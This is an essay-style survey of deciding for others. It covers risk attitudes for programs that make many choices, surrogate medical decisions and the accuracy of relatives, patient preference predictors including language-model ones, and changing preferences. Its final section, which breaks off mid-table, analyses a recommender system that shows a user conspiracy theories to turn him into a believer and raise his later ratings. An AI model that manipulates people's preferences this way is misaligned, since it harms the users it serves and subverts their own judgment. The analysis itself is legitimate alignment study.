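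Some philosophers have claimed that the default makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because survival carries large risks for the people who would then exist. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respecting other people's attitudes to risk doesn't require this caution. He argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects those attitudes and gives acceptable results when a choice affects who will exist.

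In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis, Zhou (2026) proposes different rules for different situations. When the agent knows people's attitudes, it should defer to them. When it doesn't, it may use its own judgement for a rare choice that affects few people, but should avoid risk if the choice affects many. For choices it makes often, it should maximise expected utility.

### One gamble or thousands

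A program's designer may control thousands of choices at once, while each user sees only one. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a program acts for, and shows that the answer can change what the program should do.

In one example, a program that coordinates rescues can send its team to an accident where the team will certainly save one person, or to another where the team has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. In the other, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car.

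| | Cautious choice, once | Risk-neutral choice, once | Cautious choice, repeated | Risk-neutral choice, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue (100 times) | 1 saved | 1.5 saved on average | 100 saved | 150 saved on average |
| Car (100,000 times) | 0.003 deaths on average | 0.002 deaths on average | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average |

Many people would make the cautious choice in a single case, and Thoma thinks this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 rescues, always gambling has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than always being cautious. So a designer who considers all the rescues together has a very strong reason to gamble every time.

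The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 such rescues, there is still about a 46% chance that always gambling saves fewer people than always choosing the safe option. That chance falls to 1% only after roughly 27,000 rescues.

The gambles also have to be independent, as Thoma assumes. If a program puts ten thousand people's savings into the same shares, one crash can hit all of them, so the designer faces a single large gamble.

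Designers usually build programs to maximise the expected value of some measure of success, which makes the programs risk-neutral about that measure. Thoma argues that this tacitly adopts the designer's perspective rather than the users'. Reasonable users disagree about risk and have to live with what happens in their own case, so they could be given a setting for it, as some philosophers have proposed for ethical choices. But from the designer's perspective, letting every self-driving car be cautious would almost certainly lead to more deaths. Thoma doesn't choose between the two perspectives, and argues that each requires a sacrifice.

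The designer's argument is weaker for a program that finds people flats. Suppose the program holds out for 10,000 users' favourite flats, with a 70% chance of success each time. About 7,000 users will get their favourite and about 3,000 will get neither flat. The designer can predict these totals quite accurately, but each user still has a 30% chance of losing both flats. Unless the lucky users compensate the unlucky ones, the large numbers don't make the gamble any safer for Viktor, and the program should use his attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines how developers could match a program's attitude to its user's, and what limits they should set. (Respecting everyone's attitude also causes clashes when one choice affects a whole group, a problem for the discussion of combining preferences.)

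### How people choose for others

Psychologists and economists have compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. They measure the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give different averages.

Pavel Atanasov pooled 18 studies with 4,784 participants, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports the average effect from a third meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), and contrasts it with the much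 larger effects they found in high-stakes scenarios.

| Meta-analysis | Average difference | Differences between kinds of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasov | 0.15, more cautious for others | 0.33 more cautious where losses were possible; no clear difference for gains alone |
| Batteux and colleagues | 0.01, no clear difference | 0.30 more cautious in medicine; 0.57 more daring in relationships; no clear difference for money |
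| Polman and Wu | 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.78 in the opposite direction in some high-stakes imagined scenarios |

The overall averages differ partly because opposite effects cancel out. In Batteux and colleagues' data, people were more willing to risk rejection for a friend than for themselves, but less willing to take medical risks for someone else. The medical and relationship choices were all hypothetical, and nearly all the financial ones involved small sums, so the results may not apply to someone investing a relative's life savings.

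Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2017), students chose between certain sums and chances of winning £100. Most were cautious with their own money and less cautious with a stranger's. The ten who liked risk for themselves took less for strangers, but ten people are too few to establish a pattern. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, about a third of subjects took more risk with another person's money than with their own, and about a third took less. Only 3% differed in the same direction on all three tasks.

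Mayiwar asked 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and hospital managers, to make hypothetical choices about matters such as pensions and layoffs. They took about the same risks for themselves as for a client or colleague. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 0.25 to 0.4, so the results are evidence against the large effects in earlier high-stakes studies, but they can't rule out a difference as small as 0.10.

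Taking the same risks for others as for oneself isn't evidence of deferring to their preferences. If Ana takes the same risks for her father as for herself, she may be applying her own attitude to risk. Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would choose are only weakly related to what they choose for them. An agent who wants to defer should therefore ask the other person explicitly about risk rather than rely on what feels right.

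### When the person can't rank the options

Suppose that after seeing both flats, Viktor can't rank them, and still couldn't if £10 were added to either one. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle about such cases in 2010, and Ana could face a version of it. A letting agent puts the lease for each flat in a separate envelope, tosses a coin to decide which envelope goes on the left, and adds £10 to the one on the right. Ana must pick an envelope for her father without looking inside.

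| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Mill Street | Ground-floor flat |
| Right envelope | Ground-floor flat + £10 | Mill Street + £10 |

Hare argues for taking the money. Either envelope gives Viktor an even chance of each flat, and the right one adds £10 whichever he gets. Any way of filling the gap in his preferences supports this choice. Suppose we give Mill Street a utility of 10, the ground-floor flat 0 and the £10 a utility of 1. The left envelope then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the right one has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6. If we swap the utilities of the two flats, the expected utilities are still 5 and 6.

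The opposing argument is based on what Viktor would prefer if he knew how the coin had landed. If it landed heads, he would be choosing between the ground-floor flat plus £10 and Mill Street, and if it landed tails, between Mill Street plus £10 and the ground-floor flat. He would have no preference in either case, so Ana knows that a fully informed Viktor would not prefer the right envelope. If she should do what he would prefer with full information, she has no reason to pick it.

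Deferring to Viktor can thus mean following either the wish he would express while the envelopes are sealed or his informed preferences. If Ana asked him now, he would probably want the envelope with the £10. His informed preferences don't favour either envelope, so the second argument also allows her to take the one with the £10. The two arguments differ in practice only if taking it is a nuisance for her, because only Hare's argument gives her a reason to go to that trouble for her father.

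Gaps in preferences can also cause losses over a series of choices. Suppose Ana has secured Mill Street plus £10, and someone offers to swap it for the ground-floor flat. Her father, Viktor, can't rank the two, so she might accept. If she then swaps that flat for Mill Street without the £10, he can't rank those either, but he ends up £10 worse off than he started. Ana can prevent this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything Viktor would consider worse than any of it. A program that handles each choice separately could make both swaps without detecting the loss.

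## Deciding for someone who cannot be asked

Suppose Viktor has a stroke during his operation. He is unconscious and has caught pneumonia, and his doctors ask Ana whether to put him on a ventilator. He will almost certainly die without one. A ventilator may save him, but he might never speak or recognise her again. Ana can't ask her father what he wants, and he may never be able to tell her whether she chose well. Hospitals often face this problem, so doctors, lawyers and psychologists have studied it more closely than most other cases of choosing for someone else. They call someone in Ana's position a surrogate.

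### Three standards and their order

Medical ethics usually gives surrogates three standards to try in order:

1. If the patient left instructions that cover the situation (an advance directive), follow them.
2. If not, decide as the patient would have decided. This is substituted judgement.
3. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, choose what is best for them. This is the best-interests standard.

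Directives often don't settle the matter. In a study of 16,678 Americans who had died, cited in *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014), only 10% had a living will, a directive that lists the treatments a person would want. Many living wills are also too vague to apply to a real case. If Viktor had written "no heroic measures", Ana would still have to work out whether a week on a ventilator was heroic.

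*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides substituted judgement into a question and a claim. The question is what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they had the capacity. The claim is that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Ana could answer the question correctly and still reject the claim, for instance because she thinks her father's view of disability is too bleak.

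The question is strange because if Viktor could decide, he would not be in these circumstances. People often make sense of it by imagining that he wakes for a few minutes, understands his condition and knows that he will soon be unconscious again. His answer then would be an informed preference, which may differ from anything he said before the stroke.

Legal systems rank the standards differently. Most American states tell surrogates to use substituted judgement, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before a family could end life-sustaining treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the general rule. Anyone applying it must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and doctors must obey a valid refusal of treatment that the patient made in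 advance. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Singapore who are deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests, but don't have to follow the patient's care plan or a legally appointed surrogate.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires measures concerning a person's legal capacity to respect their "rights, will and preferences", and does not mention best interests. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention added that if nobody can establish an adult's will and preferences, decisions should follow the "best interpretation" of them instead of the adult's best interests.

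For an unconscious patient whose family knows them well, this comes close to substituted judgement. It makes more difference for someone who is awake but confused. If Viktor kept pulling out his breathing tube, substituted judgement would have Ana ask what he would decide if he could think clearly, but under the convention his present will counts too. (Directives that conflict with the present wishes of a person with dementia belong to the discussion of changing preferences.)

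### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot check a surrogate's decision against what an unconscious patient wants, so they question people who can still answer. In one scenario, the person imagines that a major stroke has left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. They say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogate separately predicts their answer.

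In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

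In a randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues (2001), *Advance directives as acts of communication*, reading a patient's directive did not help surrogates predict the patient's treatment choices. The researchers assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, and the surrogates they had chosen, to five groups. Surrogates in the control group predicted the patient's choices about four treatments in nine illness scenarios without any help. In the other groups, surrogates first read a directive that described either the patient's choices in specific scenarios or the patient's values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

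None of these groups did significantly better than the control group for any illness or treatment. But among patients who had never completed a directive before, discussion made the pairs more comfortable and more convinced that the surrogate understood. Ana's confidence that she knows her father's wishes is therefore weak evidence that she does.

Surrogates seem to rely partly on what they would want for themselves. In 2001 Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own treatment wishes than to the patients'. This is somewhat reasonable, since relatives often share values. But if Ana can't think of any treatment that she and her father would disagree about, she is probably describing her own wishes instead of his.

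When in doubt, relatives also tend to guess that the patient would want treatment. Frey and colleagues found this in a study of 64 Swiss families. They picked one member of each family at random to play the patient and asked the others to predict that person's choices in 24 scenarios.

Consulting the whole family made little difference. Families were right 71% of the time after a discussion and 72% by majority vote, compared with 68% for the patient's chosen surrogate and 67% for a relative picked at random. These differences are too small to be reliable. Counting tied votes as requests for treatment instead of refusals also lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 64%.

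### What 68% is worth

The patients were choosing between accepting and refusing a treatment, so a coin toss would be right half the time. Surrogates clearly do better than that, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) still describes them as no more reliable than chance.

A harder comparison is with a stranger who knows what most people choose. In one survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting refusal for every such patient would be right 75% of the time. If people were evenly divided about a treatment, the same strategy would be right only half the time.

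Accuracy therefore varies widely around the 68% average. In scenarios where more than two-thirds of Frey and colleagues' patients wanted treatment, the various ways of deciding were right about 85% of the time. Accuracy was about 70% where more than two-thirds refused treatment, and about 60% where opinion was more evenly divided. In these divided scenarios, always guessing the more popular choice would have been right between 50% and 66% of the time, so knowing the patient may have added very little.

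*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a simple rule derived from opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where the comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the others.

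Two methods can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different patients. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right about those 80 and wrong about all 20 who want the treatment. Relatives who are right about four-fifths of each group are also 80% accurate, but they are right about 16 of the 20 who want the treatment, so a patient with unusual wishes is much better off with the relatives.

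### Patients who change their minds

Patients can also change their minds between writing a directive and needing it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked patients about their preferences more than once. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, the review found that most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Even a perfect record of patients' earlier preferences would then be out of date for about three in ten of them. By comparison, relatives' 68% accuracy looks less like a failure to pay attention.

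Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found even less stability in 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. More changes appeared in studies that questioned patients more often.

Asking patients the same question more times would produce more apparent changes even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose every patient has a settled preference but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because they are tired or misunderstand the question. If a researcher asks twice, 18% of patients will contradict themselves. If the researcher asks five times, 41% will.

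Some changes in preference are probably real, because they accompany changes in patients' circumstances. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when the time comes instead of relying on documents written long before.

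Ana might hope that her father's broad aims are more stable than his opinions about ventilators. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study that followed frail older people for 24 weeks, partly supports this. The importance they placed on being comfortable stayed the same for 86% of them, but the importance they placed on living longer, which matters most for Ana's decision, stayed the same for only 61%. Murali and colleagues found no overall difference in stability between goals and specific preferences.

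### Predicting from similar patients

If a crude rule can match relatives, a more detailed one might do better. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use survey data on how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A doctor would enter Viktor's details and condition, and the program would estimate how likely he was to want the ventilator.

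In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built a version for a single decision. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records usually contain, and the third used more personal information about people's preferences. All three predicted better than the people's partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

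The gain over guessing the majority's choice seems small. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed answers from 1,469 older adults in the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 65.2% wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone in that sample would be right that often. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the best model was right for only five more people in every hundred.

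In the same analysis, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who is resuscitated outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. A program trained on everyone's answers therefore learns to predict what people want when they overestimate their chances. If substituted judgement means choosing what Viktor would decide after a doctor had explained the odds, a program that perfectly predicted his survey answer could still get that decision wrong.

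Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that such predictions could inform relatives as well as replace them. Ana could use Bayes' rule to combine a prediction with her own judgment. Suppose she has the average surrogate's 68% chance of being right, whether or not her father would want the ventilator. The table gives the probability that he would want it.

| Share of similar patients who want the ventilator | If Ana thinks he would want it | If Ana thinks he would refuse it |
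|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% |
| 70% | 83% | 52% |
| 90% | 95% | 81% |

If 70% of similar patients want the ventilator, Ana's father is still slightly more likely than not to want it, even if Ana thinks he would refuse. Her prediction deserves much more weight if she remembers a clear conversation with him about it. If such a prediction is right 90% of the time, the probability that he wants the ventilator falls to 21%. This calculation counts the same evidence twice if Ana's prediction is partly a guess about what most people want.

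### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics object that relying on statistics about other people, even accurate ones, doesn't respect the individual patient. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed in 2024 training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and other data to estimate what that patient would choose. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race to build more personalised predictors, on the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want.

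Early experiments with language models have been small or artificial. Cheng and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a sample of people's choices between hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict other choices. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and giving it more than ten hardly helped.

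Sim and colleagues asked 15 people to train a program based on GPT-4o to act as their surrogate in five resuscitation scenarios. The participants agreed with 86.7% of the program's decisions, but the study did not compare it with human surrogates. They had also just told the program about their preferences, which incapacitated patients can't do.

All these experiments use hypothetical choices. A healthy person imagining a coma may choose differently from someone about to have a dangerous operation, and a surrogate at a bedside may reason less clearly than one filling in a questionnaire. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest also studying people close to losing capacity. Researchers could use earlier data to predict each person's preferences, ask the person shortly before they lost capacity, and ask again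 if they recovered. This would be a better test, although illness may have changed the people who recover.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that a personalised predictor is worth building. If Viktor's messages show what he would have wanted, Ana and the doctors can read them. Training a model on them removes useful context, such as when he wrote a message, to whom, and whether he was joking. If his messages contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns learned from other people. It may still write in his style, so Ana could mistake a guess about the average patient for her father's own view.

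Marchegiani proposes a program that searches the patient's records and shows relatives the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context. Relatives and doctors would then decide what the passages mean.

Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, so they don't answer this dilemma directly. They accept that language models are sensitive to wording and that nobody has yet completed and tested the system they propose. But human surrogates make mistakes too, and Earp and colleagues argue that researchers should build a predictor and compare it with the alternatives. They also think relatives might find the decision less distressing if they knew a prediction was based on information about the patient.

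The dilemma is less severe when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose Viktor never mentioned ventilators, but Ana has five clues that he would refuse one, including that he twice left hospital against advice and that he dreaded being a burden. If each clue is 1.5 times as likely from someone who would refuse a ventilator as from someone who would accept one, and Ana starts at 50%, together they raise the probability that he would refuse to 88%. If all five come from one miserable week in hospital, they may be worth no more than a single clue, which would raise it to only 60%.

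In such a case no single passage settles the question, so Ana could learn something from a program that weighed the clues well that she would not learn from reading any one of them. Marchegiani's search program could still find all five passages, and Ana might be better than a model at recognising that they describe the same bad week. It would take experiments to find out whether she or a model weighs such clues better. Researchers could also check whether a personalised model relies on the patient's words by removing them and seeing whether its predictions get worse.

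### Whether accuracy is the right test

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a patient may consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose Viktor would think it three times as bad to die when he wanted treatment as to be treated when he didn't. Ana should then choose the ventilator if there is more than a 25% chance that he would want it, even if he would probably refuse it. If he would instead think unwanted treatment twice as bad as an unwanted death, she should choose the ventilator only if that chance is above 67%.

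The tendency to favour treatment lowered accuracy in Frey and colleagues' study, but it could be sensible in a real decision if the doctors can stop treatment later. Ana might agree to the ventilator for a week and then reconsider. Treating her father would then be a less serious mistake if it turned out to be wrong, unless a week on a ventilator is what he feared.

Patients also care about who decides. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 people recruited in retirement homes to rank six ways of making a decision for an incapacitated patient. A surrogate chosen by the patient ranked first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. A statistical rule ranked last. The family-based methods in the study were about equally accurate, so people did not have to give up accuracy to get the method they preferred.

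Other evidence suggests that people object less to a program that advises than to one that decides. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe Wendler and colleagues' survey of 1,169 people. In it, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates also supported using one. The other five thought that surrogates should follow the patient's best interests instead of predicted preferences.

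Many patients want their surrogates to have some leeway in following their instructions. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway a surrogate should have to override their directive if doing so would be better for the patient. Of these patients, 39% would have given no leeway, 31% complete leeway, and the rest something in between.

The usual experiments don't account for such differences. If Viktor would refuse a ventilator but wants Ana to have the final say, and she agrees to one, a researcher would count her decision as a mistake even though he authorised her to make it. Surrogates still can't ignore what patients want, because patients who wanted to give no leeway would object to a relative who used it, and a surrogate who claims to have leeway may only be imposing their own wishes.

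As with risk, people can have preferences about how someone else should choose for them. Before the operation, Ana could have asked her father which treatments he would accept and how closely he wanted her to follow his answers.

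## Acting when preferences change, or when the agent changes them

Suppose Viktor comes through the operation with a clear mind, and Ana can ask him anything. He can tell her what he wants now, but he may live with her choice for ten years, and the choice may change what he wants. He now rates staying on Mill Street at 6 and moving to the flat by the clinic at 3. Ana knows several people who made a similar move and came to love it, so she expects his ratings to change if he moves.

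| | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor now | 6 | 3 |
| Viktor later, if he stays | 6 | 3 |
| Viktor later, if he moves | 2 | 9 |

Viktor now prefers to stay, but he will later prefer whichever option Ana chooses for him, so she can't decide by asking which one he will be glad of. She could add his present rating of each option to the rating he would later give it if she chose it. Staying then scores 6 + 6 = 12 and moving scores 3 + 9 = 12, so the answer depends on how much weight each rating deserves. This assumes that the present and later ratings are on the same scale.

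### Which self to follow

The simplest rule is to follow the preferences Viktor has now, since only his present self can give instructions or correct a mistake. The rule goes wrong when people neglect their own futures. In Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety.

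Erik may want the trip only if he will still enjoy it, in which case he should keep his £50. But people can also want something for the future whether or not they will still want it then. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest in the future even if one has by then become dishonest and stopped caring. Ana should therefore find out why her father wants to stay. If he only wants to live wherever he will be happiest, her forecast is a reason for him to change his mind, but if he wants to keep reading to his neighbour, he may still want to stay after hearing it.

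Bykvist's own rule is to judge each life by the attitude the person would have while leading it. Viktor would rate moving at 9 if he moved and staying at 6 if he stayed, so moving is better for him. How he would feel about the life he wasn't leading doesn't matter. Bykvist supports this with the example of a person who would hate both of two lives if they led the first, and love both if they led the second. They would be indifferent between the two lives whichever they led, but the second is clearly better for them.

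To keep the problem manageable, Bykvist assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and sets aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. Viktor has such a conflict, because he would dislike the new flat at first.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person at different times as a group of selves and takes a weighted average of their utilities. If Viktor's present self has weight *w* and his later self has the rest, then

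value of moving = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Staying is worth 6 whatever the weights, so Ana should choose it if *w* is more than one half. Pettigrew would base the weights on how closely the selves are connected, for instance by shared memories, beliefs and values. Moving would change Viktor's values, which is a reason to give less weight to the self who has moved. If that self gets 40% of the weight, moving is worth only 5.4.

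The preferences of past selves can count too, especially if the present self benefits from sacrifices those selves made. If Viktor went without holidays for twenty years to save for a house in the mountains, Pettigrew's approach gives his old wish for the house some weight even if Viktor no longer cares about mountains.

Pettigrew's weights are hard to measure, and an agent can easily pick the ones that give the answer it wants. The answer also depends on how the agent divides up the time. If Ana counts each of the next ten years equally and expects only the first to be unhappy, moving is worth (3 + 9 × 9) ÷ 10 = 8.4. It would be more honest to tell her father what she expects and ask how much the first year should count.

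### Why being glad afterwards proves little

Expecting to be glad you made a choice doesn't always justify it, though people often reason this way. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. She should still wait, because her present self strongly prefers to.

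Whether you will be glad of a choice also depends on the wrong comparison, because you will judge both options by the preferences you have after choosing. Suppose pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while pill B makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by chocolate. If you choose pill B, you will be glad you had chocolate, and if you choose pill A, you will wish you had had chocolate, but pill A is obviously the better choice because you will love what you eat. Similarly, Viktor's later rating of 9 for moving should be compared with the 6 he would give staying if he stayed, not the 2 he would give it after moving.

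Choosing something can also make a person like it more. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that this happens most often when the person's initial preference was weak or uncertain. A principal's contentment may therefore be an effect of the choice, so it doesn't prove that the agent chose well.

### Experiences whose value nobody can know beforehand

Ana could forecast her father's later ratings, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences make such forecasts impossible. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people something they can only learn by having it, such as what a durian tastes like. A personally transformative experience changes what they value. Becoming a parent can do both, so someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know how much they would value it, or whether to go by their present values or the new ones.

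Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future utilities as uncertain, like anything else they don't know. If Viktor has an even chance of later rating the move at 9 or at 1, his expected later rating is 5. Averaging that equally with his present rating of 3 gives 4, so he should stay. Paul objects that relying on statistics about other people in this way alienates someone from their own choice. This objection is weaker against Ana, because she already depends on outside evidence about her father. She could also arrange for him to spend a fortnight in the new flat, though nobody can try out parenthood this way.

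Changes in attitudes to risk are harder to handle. Pettigrew's blog post *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* describes a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient who has one of two ailments.

| | Ailment 1 (25%) | Ailment 2 (75%) | Risk-neutral value | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |

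The patient is cautious and would choose treatment 1. But if it produces the worse result, the patient will become risk-neutral and wish the doctor had chosen treatment 2. If only the patient's utilities changed, the doctor could average the old and new utilities of each outcome. For example, if treatment 1 would reduce the patient's utility for its worse result from 7 to 1, the doctor could use 4. An attitude to risk, however, applies to the whole gamble, and this patient's attitude depends on how the gamble turns out. Pettigrew considers several ways to combine the old and new attitudes and finds problems with all of them.

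### The patient with dementia

Suppose that ten years ago Viktor wrote that if he ever had severe dementia, doctors should not treat him for pneumonia. He now has both, and antibiotics would probably cure the pneumonia. He doesn't remember writing the directive, and he enjoys his tea, his dog and the same three songs every afternoon.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued for following the earlier self's wishes. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and imagined that she had signed a directive like Viktor's. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes their whole life go well. He thought people with severe dementia could no longer form such convictions, so the earlier ones still applied. On his view, overriding the directive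 would violate the autonomy Margo had when she signed it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that policy should protect the patient as they are now. People who sign directives often know little about dementia and may picture constant misery. Once they are ill, they can no longer correct the mistake. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about the overall shape of their lives. If dementia changes someone's psychology enough, it is unclear why the person who signed the directive, whose concerns were so different, should have authority over the patient. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later challenged Dworkin's view of the illness, arguing that many patients can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan their lives around those values.

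Pettigrew's weights don't settle the dispute, because the Viktor who wrote the directive and the patient he became are so weakly connected that each could give the other little weight. Ana is neither of them, so she has no natural standpoint for setting the weights.

The directive's wording can help Ana decide. If Viktor wrote it because he expected to be frightened and in pain, his present contentment is a good reason to treat him. If he wrote "even if I seem happy", he anticipated this situation, and Dresser's point about ignorance is much weaker, though her concern for the present patient still applies. If Ana can't tell which he meant, treating this infection still lets her refuse treatment for the next one, whereas refusing now can't be undone.

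### Making people easier to please

In these cases the change in preferences was a side effect. But an agent whose only aim is to satisfy someone can do so either by giving them what they want or by changing their preferences to ones it can easily satisfy. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being happily married, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as desires for mindless work and television. If he took it, more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime.

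Most people would refuse the pill. Rawls objected that measuring everyone's satisfaction on a single scale treats people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty or conviction for a higher score. Bykvist's rule seems open to this objection. Suppose Arneson would rate his present life at 8, and the pill would make him rate the new one at 10. Bykvist's rule then favours the pill, even if Arneson now rates the new life at 1. Pettigrew's rule favours the pill only if the new self has more than 78% of the weight, which is unlikely when the two selves share so few values.

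Some philosophers instead hold that it is good to satisfy a preference someone has, but not to create a preference in order to satisfy it. This view rules out the pill, but it also implies that a teacher deserves no credit for the pleasure a pupil comes to take in music, unless the pupil already wanted to learn to enjoy it.

### Eight ways to score an agent that can change preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the parameter θ that describes the person's preferences is known, but each action can change θ as well as the world, whereas in an assistance game θ is hidden but fixed. Each value of θ has its own reward function. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

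In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100, so the total after three is +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him if it expects to interact with him for long enough.

The paper compares eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. To apply them to Viktor, we can count the present and the later period as one round each and treat staying as the outcome if the agent does nothing.

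| Notion | Preferences it uses | Choice for Viktor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has in each round | Tie, 12 to 12 | Approval the agent created can outweigh his first objection |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with, for both rounds | Move, 18 to 12 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Stay, 12 to 6 | Locks in his early preferences |
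| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the agent | Stay, 12 to 6 | No credit for helping him develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has in each round, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Stay | Often forbids doing anything useful |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for this round only | Stay, 6 to 3 | The agent can't plan and misses delayed harm |
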